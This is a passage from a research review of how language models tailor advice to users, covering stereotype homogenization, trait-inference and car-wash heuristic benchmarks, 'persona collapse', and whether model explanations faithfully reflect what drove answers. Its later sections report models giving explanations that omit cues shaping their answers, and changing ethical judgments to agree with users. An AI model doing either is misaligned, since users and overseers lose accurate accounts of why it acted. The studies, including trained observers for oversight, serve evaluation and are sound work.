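| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
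| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, by 0.03 to 0.27. The same five had homogenization rates above 50%, and their answers were closer to the typical answers of people's real groups than to those of randomly shuffled groups. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gained accuracy by moving their answers for each person towards the typical answers of that person's group.

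When the models were given a conversation instead of a profile, the rate fell in all seven. It dropped from 80.8% to 32.4% for GPT-5.1, but only from 83.2% to 71.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a compact profile makes a model retrieve a group stereotype, while a conversation surrounds the same facts with details about the individual.

### What a lower homogenization rate means

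A lower homogenization rate doesn't show that a model predicts a person's answers more accurately. Suppose a group's typical answers to two questions are both 5, and one member answers 8 and 2. A guess of 6 and 4 is closer to the group's answers than the member's own answers are, so it counts as homogenized. A guess of 1 and 9 is farther away, so it doesn't count, although it puts the member on the wrong side of the group on both questions.

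The accuracy figures suggest that something like this happened. The rate fell most in GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and both were less accurate with a conversation than with no information. Qwen2.5-72B, which stayed close to the group, kept most of the accuracy it had gained from the profile.

This is less surprising because another model, GPT-5, wrote the user's side of the conversations from the demographic profile, so they contained invented details but no new evidence about what the real respondent valued. Those details and the topic could still change the answers. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was 21% after career conversations and 44% after investment ones. Similarly, the topic of an earlier conversation changed the salaries that models recommended.

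Longer conversations lowered the rate further in some models. GPT-5.1's rate stayed above 80% after one or three turns about careers and fell to 24% after five, while Qwen2.5-72B's was still 73% after five. Zhong and colleagues attribute the fall to accumulating details about the person, but any long conversation about careers might have the same effect.

The study also tested 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. When given these instead of a profile, three of the four models gave answers significantly further from the group's typical ones. This is better evidence that the form of the information matters, but it again measures distance from the group, not closeness to the person. A stronger test would use conversations in which a stated identity clashes with stereotyped content, as some studies of models' internal states do.

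A high rate with a profile isn't necessarily a fault either. A forecaster who knows only someone's group can usually do no better than guess the group's typical answers, and would then have a rate close to 100%. Good predictions generally vary less than the things they predict. For the standard method of least squares,

variance of predictions = R² × variance of actual answers

If the known facts explain a fifth of the variation in people's answers, the predictions should vary only a fifth as much as the answers, measured by variance. The 50% baseline describes how much real people differ, so predictions based on six facts shouldn't be expected to match it. The rate can still reveal a problem when accuracy does not improve. For example, the profile made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate, and the model still placed 69% of people closer to their group than they really were.

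### A person's own earlier answers

In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) gave a model real evidence about individuals. They showed 300 people four images each from a set of 12 inkblots and abstract artworks, and asked them to name three objects, three concepts and a feeling that each image brought to mind.

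GPT-4o mini did the same task in two ways. In the first, it received only a group identity, such as "You are a Republican". In the second, a *leave-one-out* test, it received no group identity but saw one person's real answers to three images and predicted that person's answers to the fourth.

GPT-4o mini's responses varied more from person to person when it was given each person's own answers than when it was given a group identity, but they still varied less than people's actual answers. The researchers attribute this to how language models work and doubt that better prompting would solve it. The evidence doesn't establish that, because someone's answers to three inkblots may reveal little about their answer to the fourth. In that case, even an ideal forecaster would make similar guesses for everyone. The comparison also measured how varied the answers were, which doesn't show how well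 each prediction fitted its person.

The same study has clearer evidence about labels. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to tell from the words alone which of two groups a set of answers came from. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of the answers | Introvert or extrovert | Republican or Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| People answering for themselves | 60.0% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o mini given a group identity | 77.3% | 50.5% |
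| People predicting each group's answers | 77.1% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o mini predicting each group's answers | 99.9% | 90.4% |

Introverts and extroverts saw much the same things in the images. People predicted that they would differ somewhat, and GPT-4o mini predicted that they would differ almost completely. The human predictions may exaggerate what people normally believe, because the researchers had falsely told participants that research had found such differences. Using a Llama model as the judge gave a similar pattern. Both models are small and date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

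### Trait labels and examples of preferences

A user's history can also suggest a trait that nobody has named. For example, a user might like trying new things, find parties draining and avoid small talk, but have once mentioned a rooftop mixer. A model that searches the history for weekend plans might recommend the mixer, while one that uses the overall pattern might suggest trying something new with one or two close friends.

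This example comes from *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can make such inferences. Its 1,200 pairs of preferences and questions are built around the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each question, a model chose which of four options would suit the user best. It never received a preference that directly answered the question. In the most helpful condition, it received five preferences from other situations that reflected the same trait.

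| Model | No information | Five matching preferences | Preferences and trait label | Trait labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 25.8% | 63.0% | 76.0% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.8% | 88.8% | 89.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 97.8% |

The five examples were enough for the two stronger models, and adding a label made almost no difference. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, benefited from having both the examples and a label.

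The label condition in the last column also hid the question and the text of the four options. The model saw only a trait, such as high extraversion, and a set of trait scores for each option, and it had to find the closest match. GPT-4o mini and Gemini could do this and Llama could not. That is weak evidence about whether they could work out what an extrovert would like, so the column doesn't show that a label works as well as examples in strong models and much worse in weak ones.

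The researchers also used trait labels to select the examples, choosing five preferences that pointed towards the right answer, whereas a real history is unsorted. They had used both of the models with nearly perfect scores to make the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and GPT-4o mini filtered them. When 15 people tried to pick the option that matched a stated preference, they agreed with the intended answer 78% of the time.

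### When the evidence seems unrelated to the question

A person's history may also be informative even if it doesn't resemble the question. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with 3,504 invented people and 12,239 conversations written by language models.

In one of the two tasks, the model gives advice. A user describes an upsetting event, and the model recommends one of eight ways to cope, such as seeking support, solving the problem or seeing the event in a different light. The right answer depends on the user's personality, which shows only in earlier chats about work and hobbies. In the other task, the model judges whether the user's hobbies fit the kind of interests that go with their job, so guessing would be right half the time.

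The table shows accuracy averaged over six models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 235B, on a test set of 128 people.

| Information about the user | Coping advice | Job and hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| Full history | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| Passages closest in meaning to the question | 22.7% | 55.7% |
| Summary of the history | 24.2% | 62.2% |

For the coping advice, the differences amount to only a few of the 128 people. Social support was the right answer for 25% of people in the whole dataset, so none of these methods clearly beat recommending it to everyone.

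Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause by adding information to the prompts of two models they had fine-tuned on the task. When the user stated which strategy they preferred, both models were always right. When the prompt stated the user's personality instead, accuracy rose only from about 18% to about 21%. The models therefore failed mainly at connecting personality to strategy, rather than at inferring personality from the history. Training models on worked examples that spelled out this connection step by step raised accuracy by 44 percentage points.

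A model can score low here and still give good advice. Jiang and colleagues designed the link between traits and strategies themselves, based on research into how personality correlates with the strategies people use. For every user high in neuroticism, who tends to feel anxious or upset, the "right" strategy is either to avoid the distressing situation or to suppress unwanted thoughts. A model that recommends asking a friend for help gets no credit, although that might well be better for the user. How people with a certain trait tend to act is useful for predicting their behaviour, but it is a doubtful guide to what they should do. Jiang and colleagues warn that such links should not override what users say they want.

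### When more history helps

In both of Jiang and colleagues' tasks, performance was slightly better with a summary than with the full history it came from. The history contained the same evidence, but also much that was irrelevant to the question.

The personality-based preferences show a similar problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99% of the time with five well-chosen preferences, but only 61.5% of the time with five that reflected a mixture of traits. Giving it 25 mixed preferences did not help, and its accuracy was 59.5%. Gemma 3 4B scored 30% when an ordinary search tool picked preferences similar in meaning to the question, and 43% when the researchers trained the tool to find preferences that reflected the same trait. (The mixed preferences did not necessarily fit any one believable person, so a real history might be more useful.)

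The subject of the question also matters. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on the opinions of 5,775 real users of a debating website. The models predicted whether each user would agree with a new claim, given the user's demographic profile, the user's earlier opinions (16 on average), both or neither. The score was macro F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that counts "agree" and "disagree" equally.

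| Information | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50.5 |
| Demographic profile | 56.0 |
| Earlier opinions | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

On average, a short profile was about as useful as 16 real opinions, but this varied widely by subject. The profile alone helped a lot for politics and religion, where earlier opinions added little, but it hardly helped for sports and entertainment, where earlier opinions clearly did. Malone and colleagues suggest that political and religious beliefs are more closely tied to social identity, while tastes depend more on personal experience.

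Another, simpler reason is that the profiles included the users' own descriptions of their politics and religion, such as "Libertarian" or "Agnostic". The word "Libertarian" already sums up many of a person's political opinions, so a list of those opinions adds less. The profiles had no similar summary of users' taste in films or cars, so the models had to rely on what the users had said before.

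## Does advice follow the facts of the situation?

A request for advice can contain a misleading cue even when the user gives no personal information. For example, a short distance is usually a good reason to walk, so "walk if it's close" is a shortcut much like "tell introverts to stay home". In February 2026, a question for which this shortcut fails spread on social media. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. According to Li and colleagues, all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking.

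### The car-wash question

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked 53 models the car wash question and had them choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 42 chose walking. When each model answered ten more times, only five chose driving every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, never chose driving in those ten runs.

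The usual reason given for the wrong answer was that walking 50 metres is quicker and saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still recommended walking. Perplexity's Sonar first gave the right answer, driving, for the bad reason that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the next ten runs it gave the same reason but recommended walking.

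Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% chose driving. They only had to press one of two buttons and had little reason to think hard, so people with a real car to wash would presumably choose correctly more often.

### How distance competes with the need for a car

Li and colleagues studied how models combine the two facts. They used seven open-weight models, which let them read the probability of each answer directly, and calculated a score:

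score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop, where the user doesn't need the car. A positive score means the model favours walking. The score should fall as the distance to the coffee shop grows, but it should be negative at every distance to the car wash, because the user needs to have the car there.

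| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m | Score for car wash, 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

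Needing the car lowered the score in every model, but the score still fell with distance much as it did for coffee, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. In Qwen3.5-27B, the odds in favour of walking 10 metres were about 450 to 1 for coffee and 11 to 1 for the car wash. Needing the car cut the odds by a factor of about 40, but they still favoured walking.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that chose driving for all six wordings of the question at 100 metres. Its score for walking also fell with distance, but it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small drop was enough to produce the right answer.

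A large shift can be enough for good advice. In a similar test about carrying a heavy purchase home, four of six models chose correctly at every distance, although their curves also resembled those for a situation without the problem. The models had to answer immediately, without writing anything first, so some might do better if they could reason before answering.

### Which unstated facts models miss

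To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 everyday requests, and tested 14 models. In 142 of the requests, a fact the user doesn't state rules out the tempting option. The table shows the models' average accuracy on these 142.

| Unstated fact | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
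| A step or time limit gets in the way | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| The place doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| The chosen means can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition isn't met | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

The car-wash type was the hardest for 12 of the 14 models, with scores from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, average accuracy rose from 70% when the misleading cue was strong to 84% when it was weak.

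HOB also includes 141 rewritten requests in which the fact no longer applies and the tempting option is right. Models averaged 73.9% accuracy on these, compared with 84.2% on the originals, so some may have got the originals right just by preferring the more cautious option. But the rewrites often changed much more than the one fact, so the comparison doesn't establish this.

### Acting on a fact that isn't there

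CORE-100, a second benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 100 scenarios, each in two closely matched versions. One scenario involves a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and the edited version replaces "couch" with "lamp". Five people rated each version. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and the edit reversed their choice. Two other people had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

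In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times by choosing between two actions. The table shows how often they chose the action that the fact calls for, such as driving, when the fact was present and when it was absent. Selectivity is the difference between the two rates.

| | Fact present | Fact absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 |
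| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

All ten models acted as if an absent fact were present more often than they missed a present one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a present fact, so it would rank first in a test that included only the versions of each scenario where the fact was present. But in 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the same action when the fact was absent, so it ranked fourth in selectivity.

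Selectivity counts both errors equally, but they can have very different consequences. Driving home with a lamp wastes some fuel, while someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car. A cautious model's advice may therefore be more useful than its selectivity suggests.

Even in these more careful pairs, models often failed to account for an object that had to be at the destination. In these scenarios they chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 92 to 100% for the other kinds of fact. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. When the user asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

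When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the relevant fact, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", every model chose correctly at least 95% of the time. As a control, they added an irrelevant clause about the couch's light grey cover, which had almost no effect. The models could use the fact when the user stated it, but some often failed to infer it from the situation.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro had a higher selectivity than the human raters, and the difference was too small to be meaningful. The raters' score of 0.867 is inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the scenarios. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five raters chose the right action in each version, so the raters' selectivity could not have been lower than 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A new group of people would probably score lower than the original raters.

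### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Several researchers have tried to fix these errors with better prompts. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several prompts. The model never recommended driving when it received only the question. Adding facts about the user's car, including where it was parked, raised the share of answers that recommended driving to 30%. Telling the model to work through the situation, task, action and result raised that share to 85%.

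The improvement was fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 20 trials with the four-step instructions alone. When the same instructions were part of two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, it was right in none of the trials with the first prompt and six of 20 with the second. Only two of those six replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Five other replies mentioned this but did not recommend driving.

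Both studies used a single question whose answer is always "drive", so a prompt that made a model recommend driving for every trip would have seemed to work perfectly. Li and colleagues therefore tested three prompts on the CORE-100 pairs with GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. One prompt was to think step by step, another was to list the conditions for achieving the goal, and the third was to break the goal into steps and resources.

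Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model produced a statistically significant improvement after correction for multiple testing. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. Six of the 12 estimated changes were negative.

A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. This lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy hardly changed when the fact was present, but it was 31 percentage points more likely to act as if an absent fact were present.

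Listing conditions raised the share of HOB requests that GPT-5.4 got right all ten times from 66% to 75%. The gain wasn't just extra caution, because GPT-5.4 improved both with and without the unstated fact. On CORE-100, however, the same prompt lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.044. The two benchmarks differ in their pairs, answer format and grading, and Li and colleagues could not tell which difference caused the conflicting results.

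With the prompt, Llama 4 Scout's overall HOB score rose from 51% to 58%, but its accuracy on requests with an unstated fact fell from 67% to 57%. The whole gain came from requests in which the fact did not apply.

### A judge that makes the same mistake

Grading can also distort these results. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 replies whose choices they already knew. When GPT-5.4 received only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it graded all 480 correctly.

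They also gave the judge the scenario's original fact, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle, even when the edited question had removed it. The judge still graded every reply correctly when the fact applied, but marked 95 of the 96 correct replies as wrong when it did not. It applied a fact that no longer held, much as the tested models did. Such a judge would make any model appear to apply absent facts far too often.

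Different grading methods may partly explain why two studies conflict. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, reported that the same kinds of prompts lowered accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points when the fact was absent. One model, Qwen3-32B, graded the replies. In the later CORE-100 tests, software read each model's choice directly, and none of the three main prompts raised the rate at which any model acted on an absent fact by more than five points. The studies also used different versions of the scenarios and partly different models, so grading may not be the only reason.

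### Newer models and less familiar questions

Some newer models answer the original question correctly. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, an undated online comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all recommended driving. Each model answered only once. Claude Fable 5 called the question a "classic trick question", so it may have recognised the puzzle. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models, 22 recommended walking and 12 driving.

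Less familiar questions are a better test of whether models have overcome the shortcut. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 500 questions about everyday choices, each with a tempting option that violates a condition in the prompt. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues attribute the car-wash error to the strong link between short distances and walking in training data. In their simplest model, that link alone decides between the two cues. The distance tests suggest this is too simple, because the need for the car moved every language model towards driving.

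*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests for help with impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request includes numbers that could prompt the model to calculate something. A model succeeds if it points out the problem and doesn't go along with the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 54.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 45.5%, and the other ten models less often. Models also succeeded less often when requests contained more irrelevant numbers.

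These rates probably exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that had already led a strong model to fail. But SaliTrap shows that success on one kind of test may not carry over to another. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest selectivity on CORE-100, avoided the trap in only 14.4% of SaliTrap requests, while GPT-5.4, which was next to last on CORE-100, avoided it in 41.2%. CORE-100 always offers the right action as one of two options, but in SaliTrap the model has to reject the user's plan without being offered the right action, as it sometimes must when people ask for advice.

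Models sometimes noticed the problem and helped anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44% of all requests. When the researchers asked GLM-5.1 and three other models about the physical facts without the original task, the models answered correctly in more than 90% of the cases that had previously failed.

Adding an instruction to check whether the task was feasible also raised the success rate substantially in both models tested. But all the tasks in the benchmark are impossible, so it can't test whether the instruction would make the models reject workable plans too.

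### One style for every situation

Advice can also fail to reflect a situation because the model responds to almost everyone in the same way. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) compared model replies to 1,280 Reddit posts with the human comment that received the most votes on each post. The posts covered subjects from personal finance to domestic violence.

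Kumar and colleagues sorted replies into five styles, which they call *personas*. They used another model, GPT-5.4 nano, to judge how comforting each reply was and whether it helped the person see the situation realistically and make their own decision.

| Style | People | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healer: comforting and constructive | 46.2% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.3% |
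| Stoic: challenging and constructive | 7.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Technician: neutral and practical | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Enabler: comforting but not constructive | 20.2% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Doomer: harsh and not constructive | 20.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Kumar and colleagues call this narrowing *persona collapse*. It corresponds to the rule in the party example that uses neither the label nor the description, but it applies only to the style of the advice, and two reassuring replies can still recommend different actions. Kumar and colleagues did not add labels to the posts, so we can't tell from their study whether a label would have changed the style.

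The human replies varied partly because many different people wrote them, but they also varied with the subject. The share of human replies in a style other than Healer ranged from 26% for posts about domestic violence to 93% for posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Across all groups of posts, this share was at most 1.1% for GPT-5.1, 15.3% for Claude and 26.0% for Gemini.

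The size of the gap depends on the judge. Two other judging models classified 55 to 92% of the models' replies as Healer, but only about 14% of the human ones. The models used this style much more than people did according to all three judges. The human replies are not necessarily a good standard, since GPT-5.4 nano classified about 41% of them as Enabler or Doomer.

Training after the initial stage seems to make the reassuring style more common. In successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, the share of Healer replies rose from 27% before this training to 74% in the finished assistant.

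### Teaching a model to vary its style

Kumar and colleagues first trained the finished Olmo model to imitate human replies. This restored the variety, but where the human reply had been challenging and constructive, 57 to 68% of the imitation models' replies were harsh and unconstructive. When 178 people experienced in giving advice compared the models, they preferred the imitation models to the original in only about a quarter of comparisons, both for what the person would want to hear now and for what would help in the longer term.

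In the more successful method, the human reply determined the approach, but the model wrote its own words. Kumar and colleagues had a model reconstruct a possible rationale for each human reply. Olmo wrote some replies with this rationale and some without it, and the researchers trained it on the reply closest in style to the human one. They then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that another model rated highly for qualities such as understanding and honesty. After training, Olmo received only the user's situation.

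The new model challenged people selectively. It made a constructive challenge central to its advice in 51.0% of cases that called for one and 6.4% of cases that did not, a difference of about 45 points. The imitation models had differences of roughly 38 to 44 points, so the new method's main advantage was the quality of its replies. In a separate test, the original model's rates were 16% and 1%.

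In a second study, 159 raters compared the new model with the original. The new model had a 56.3% chance of ranking higher for expected longer-term help and a 49.5% chance for immediate preference. But raters judged its advice potentially more harmful, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, whereas the judging models had predicted less harm. The raters were assessing advice to other people, and Kumar and colleagues did not measure whether the advice left its recipients better off.

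## Do explanations and internal states show what drove the advice?

A model's explanation of its advice can leave out something that influenced it. Suppose someone writes, "I'm an introvert. It's been a long week, but I've looked forward to this party for weeks." The model advises staying home and, when asked why, gives the long week as its reason. If it would advise going when "introvert" is changed to "extrovert", then the label affected the advice, even though the explanation didn't mention it.

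An explanation is *faithful* if it names what influenced the answer. An explanation that a reader would accept is *plausible*, but it may not be faithful. A counterfactual edit can help test whether an explanation is faithful, because changing something that influenced the answer should usually change the answer. This check can mislead when several reasons are each sufficient. For example, if either the long week or the label would have been enough to produce the advice, removing just one of them leaves the advice the same.

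The check also has to be repeated. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when given the same prompt twice, so a single run can't show whether an explanation is faithful.

### Explanations that leave out the cue

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 can give unfaithful reasoning for their answers. They added a cue to the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. The cue often changed the model's answer, but the written reasoning usually justified the new answer without mentioning the cue.

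Planted cues can expose a failure, but they don't show how informative explanations are in general. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, classified short profiles and explained their answers. For example, they judged whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave.

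Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a second profile that differed in one or two features. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of one third. Over 7,000 pairs of profiles, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decided, but most of the errors remained.

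About 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died again. The stated principle can't explain both choices. The models answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

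Hidden bias does not seem to be the usual cause of misleading explanations. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common for pairs of profiles that differed in education as for pairs that did not. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no such effect. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models mostly struggle to explain how they use the most relevant facts. If the same is true of advice, an explanation could misstate how much a description mattered as easily as how much a label did.

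### Asking the model what would change its answer

A more demanding request is for a version of the prompt that would have changed the model's answer. A good reply would show a user which fact mattered. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open-weight models. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that its answer would change to a given target, and then answered the rewritten question. The rewrite was *valid* if the model gave the target answer.

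Two of the six datasets, DiscrimEval and FolkTexts, involved people. DiscrimEval is the set of yes-or-no decisions from the paraphrase tests. FolkTexts asks whether someone with a given age, education and job earns more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the share of valid rewrites for five of the models. In the "fresh" columns, the model saw only the rewritten question. In the other columns, it could also see its first answer and the request for a rewrite.

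| Model | DiscrimEval, fresh | DiscrimEval, with earlier steps | FolkTexts, fresh | FolkTexts, with earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 77% | 67% | 99% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84% | 90% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 84% | 66% | 34% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 9% | 6% | 19% |

On FolkTexts, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small nearly always gave the target answer when they could see it in the conversation, but much less often when they could not. What looked like self-knowledge was therefore partly consistency with what they had just written. A user who asks "What would have changed your mind?" can test the suggestion better in a new chat.

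Even a valid rewrite may not show what drove the advice, because a model could replace most of a profile and get a different answer without identifying the fact that had mattered. On DiscrimEval, valid rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B changed the text by an average of 61%, measured by edit distance, compared with 14% for Mistral Small.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, asked models to predict the effect of an edit rather than invent an edit themselves. The prompt contained five worked examples and a new question. The researchers asked the model whether it could still answer correctly if they removed, say, the last example. They then removed it and checked. In this test, called Behave as Claimed, the model scores a point if it correctly predicts whether its answer will be right or wrong.

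The average score was 0.52, while GPT-4.1 scored about 0.83. A model can score near one half by giving the same prediction every time. When the researchers removed the last example from maths problems, Mistral 7B scored 0.38 and predicted success in every case included in the score. Llama 3 8B scored 0.54 and predicted failure in every such case. Mistral's score may just be the share of problems it got right, and Llama's the share it got wrong. On trivia questions, GPT-4.1 did better than this, correctly predicting success in 51% of cases and failure in another 32%.

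Even a perfect score would not show that a model knew what the removed example had contributed, because a model that can solve a problem with or without the example only has to know that it can solve it. For advice, the corresponding question would be "Would you still tell me to stay home if I weren't an introvert?"

### Checking an explanation by running the edit

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system the team built at Anthropic to test explanations in this way on ordinary conversations. CHIVE samples 30 replies to each prompt. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in the replies, proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. A judge then rates how well the results support the explanation.

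In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short function that returns a random number. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 replies, so it had been relying on the names instead of the code. In another case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" turned a story that the user wanted to be light-hearted into one about psychological decline. The story remained a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted".

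Each investigation also supplies test questions about whether a given edit changes the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. These cutoffs make the true/false labels reliable but leave out moderate effects. They would exclude, for example, the 39-point average rise in advice to decline invitations after autism disclosure.

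They used such questions to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would affect their own replies. The training also helped on a different task, in which the prompt contained either a post asking who was in the wrong, with the user's own opinion added, or an exam question with a hint about the answer. On new questions from CHIVE, both trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation.

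Training the models to explain their behaviour freely worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On the more varied CHIVE questions, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

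A model's explanations deserve extra weight if it has information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks, but there is conflicting evidence on whether models have such information. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own.

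*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that a trained "observer" has a large advantage over simply asking the assistant about its conduct. The observer is Qwen3.6-27B, trained to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role outside the conversation with the user. In one test, it had to detect when the assistant had changed an ethical judgment to agree with the user. Across all the tests, the observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

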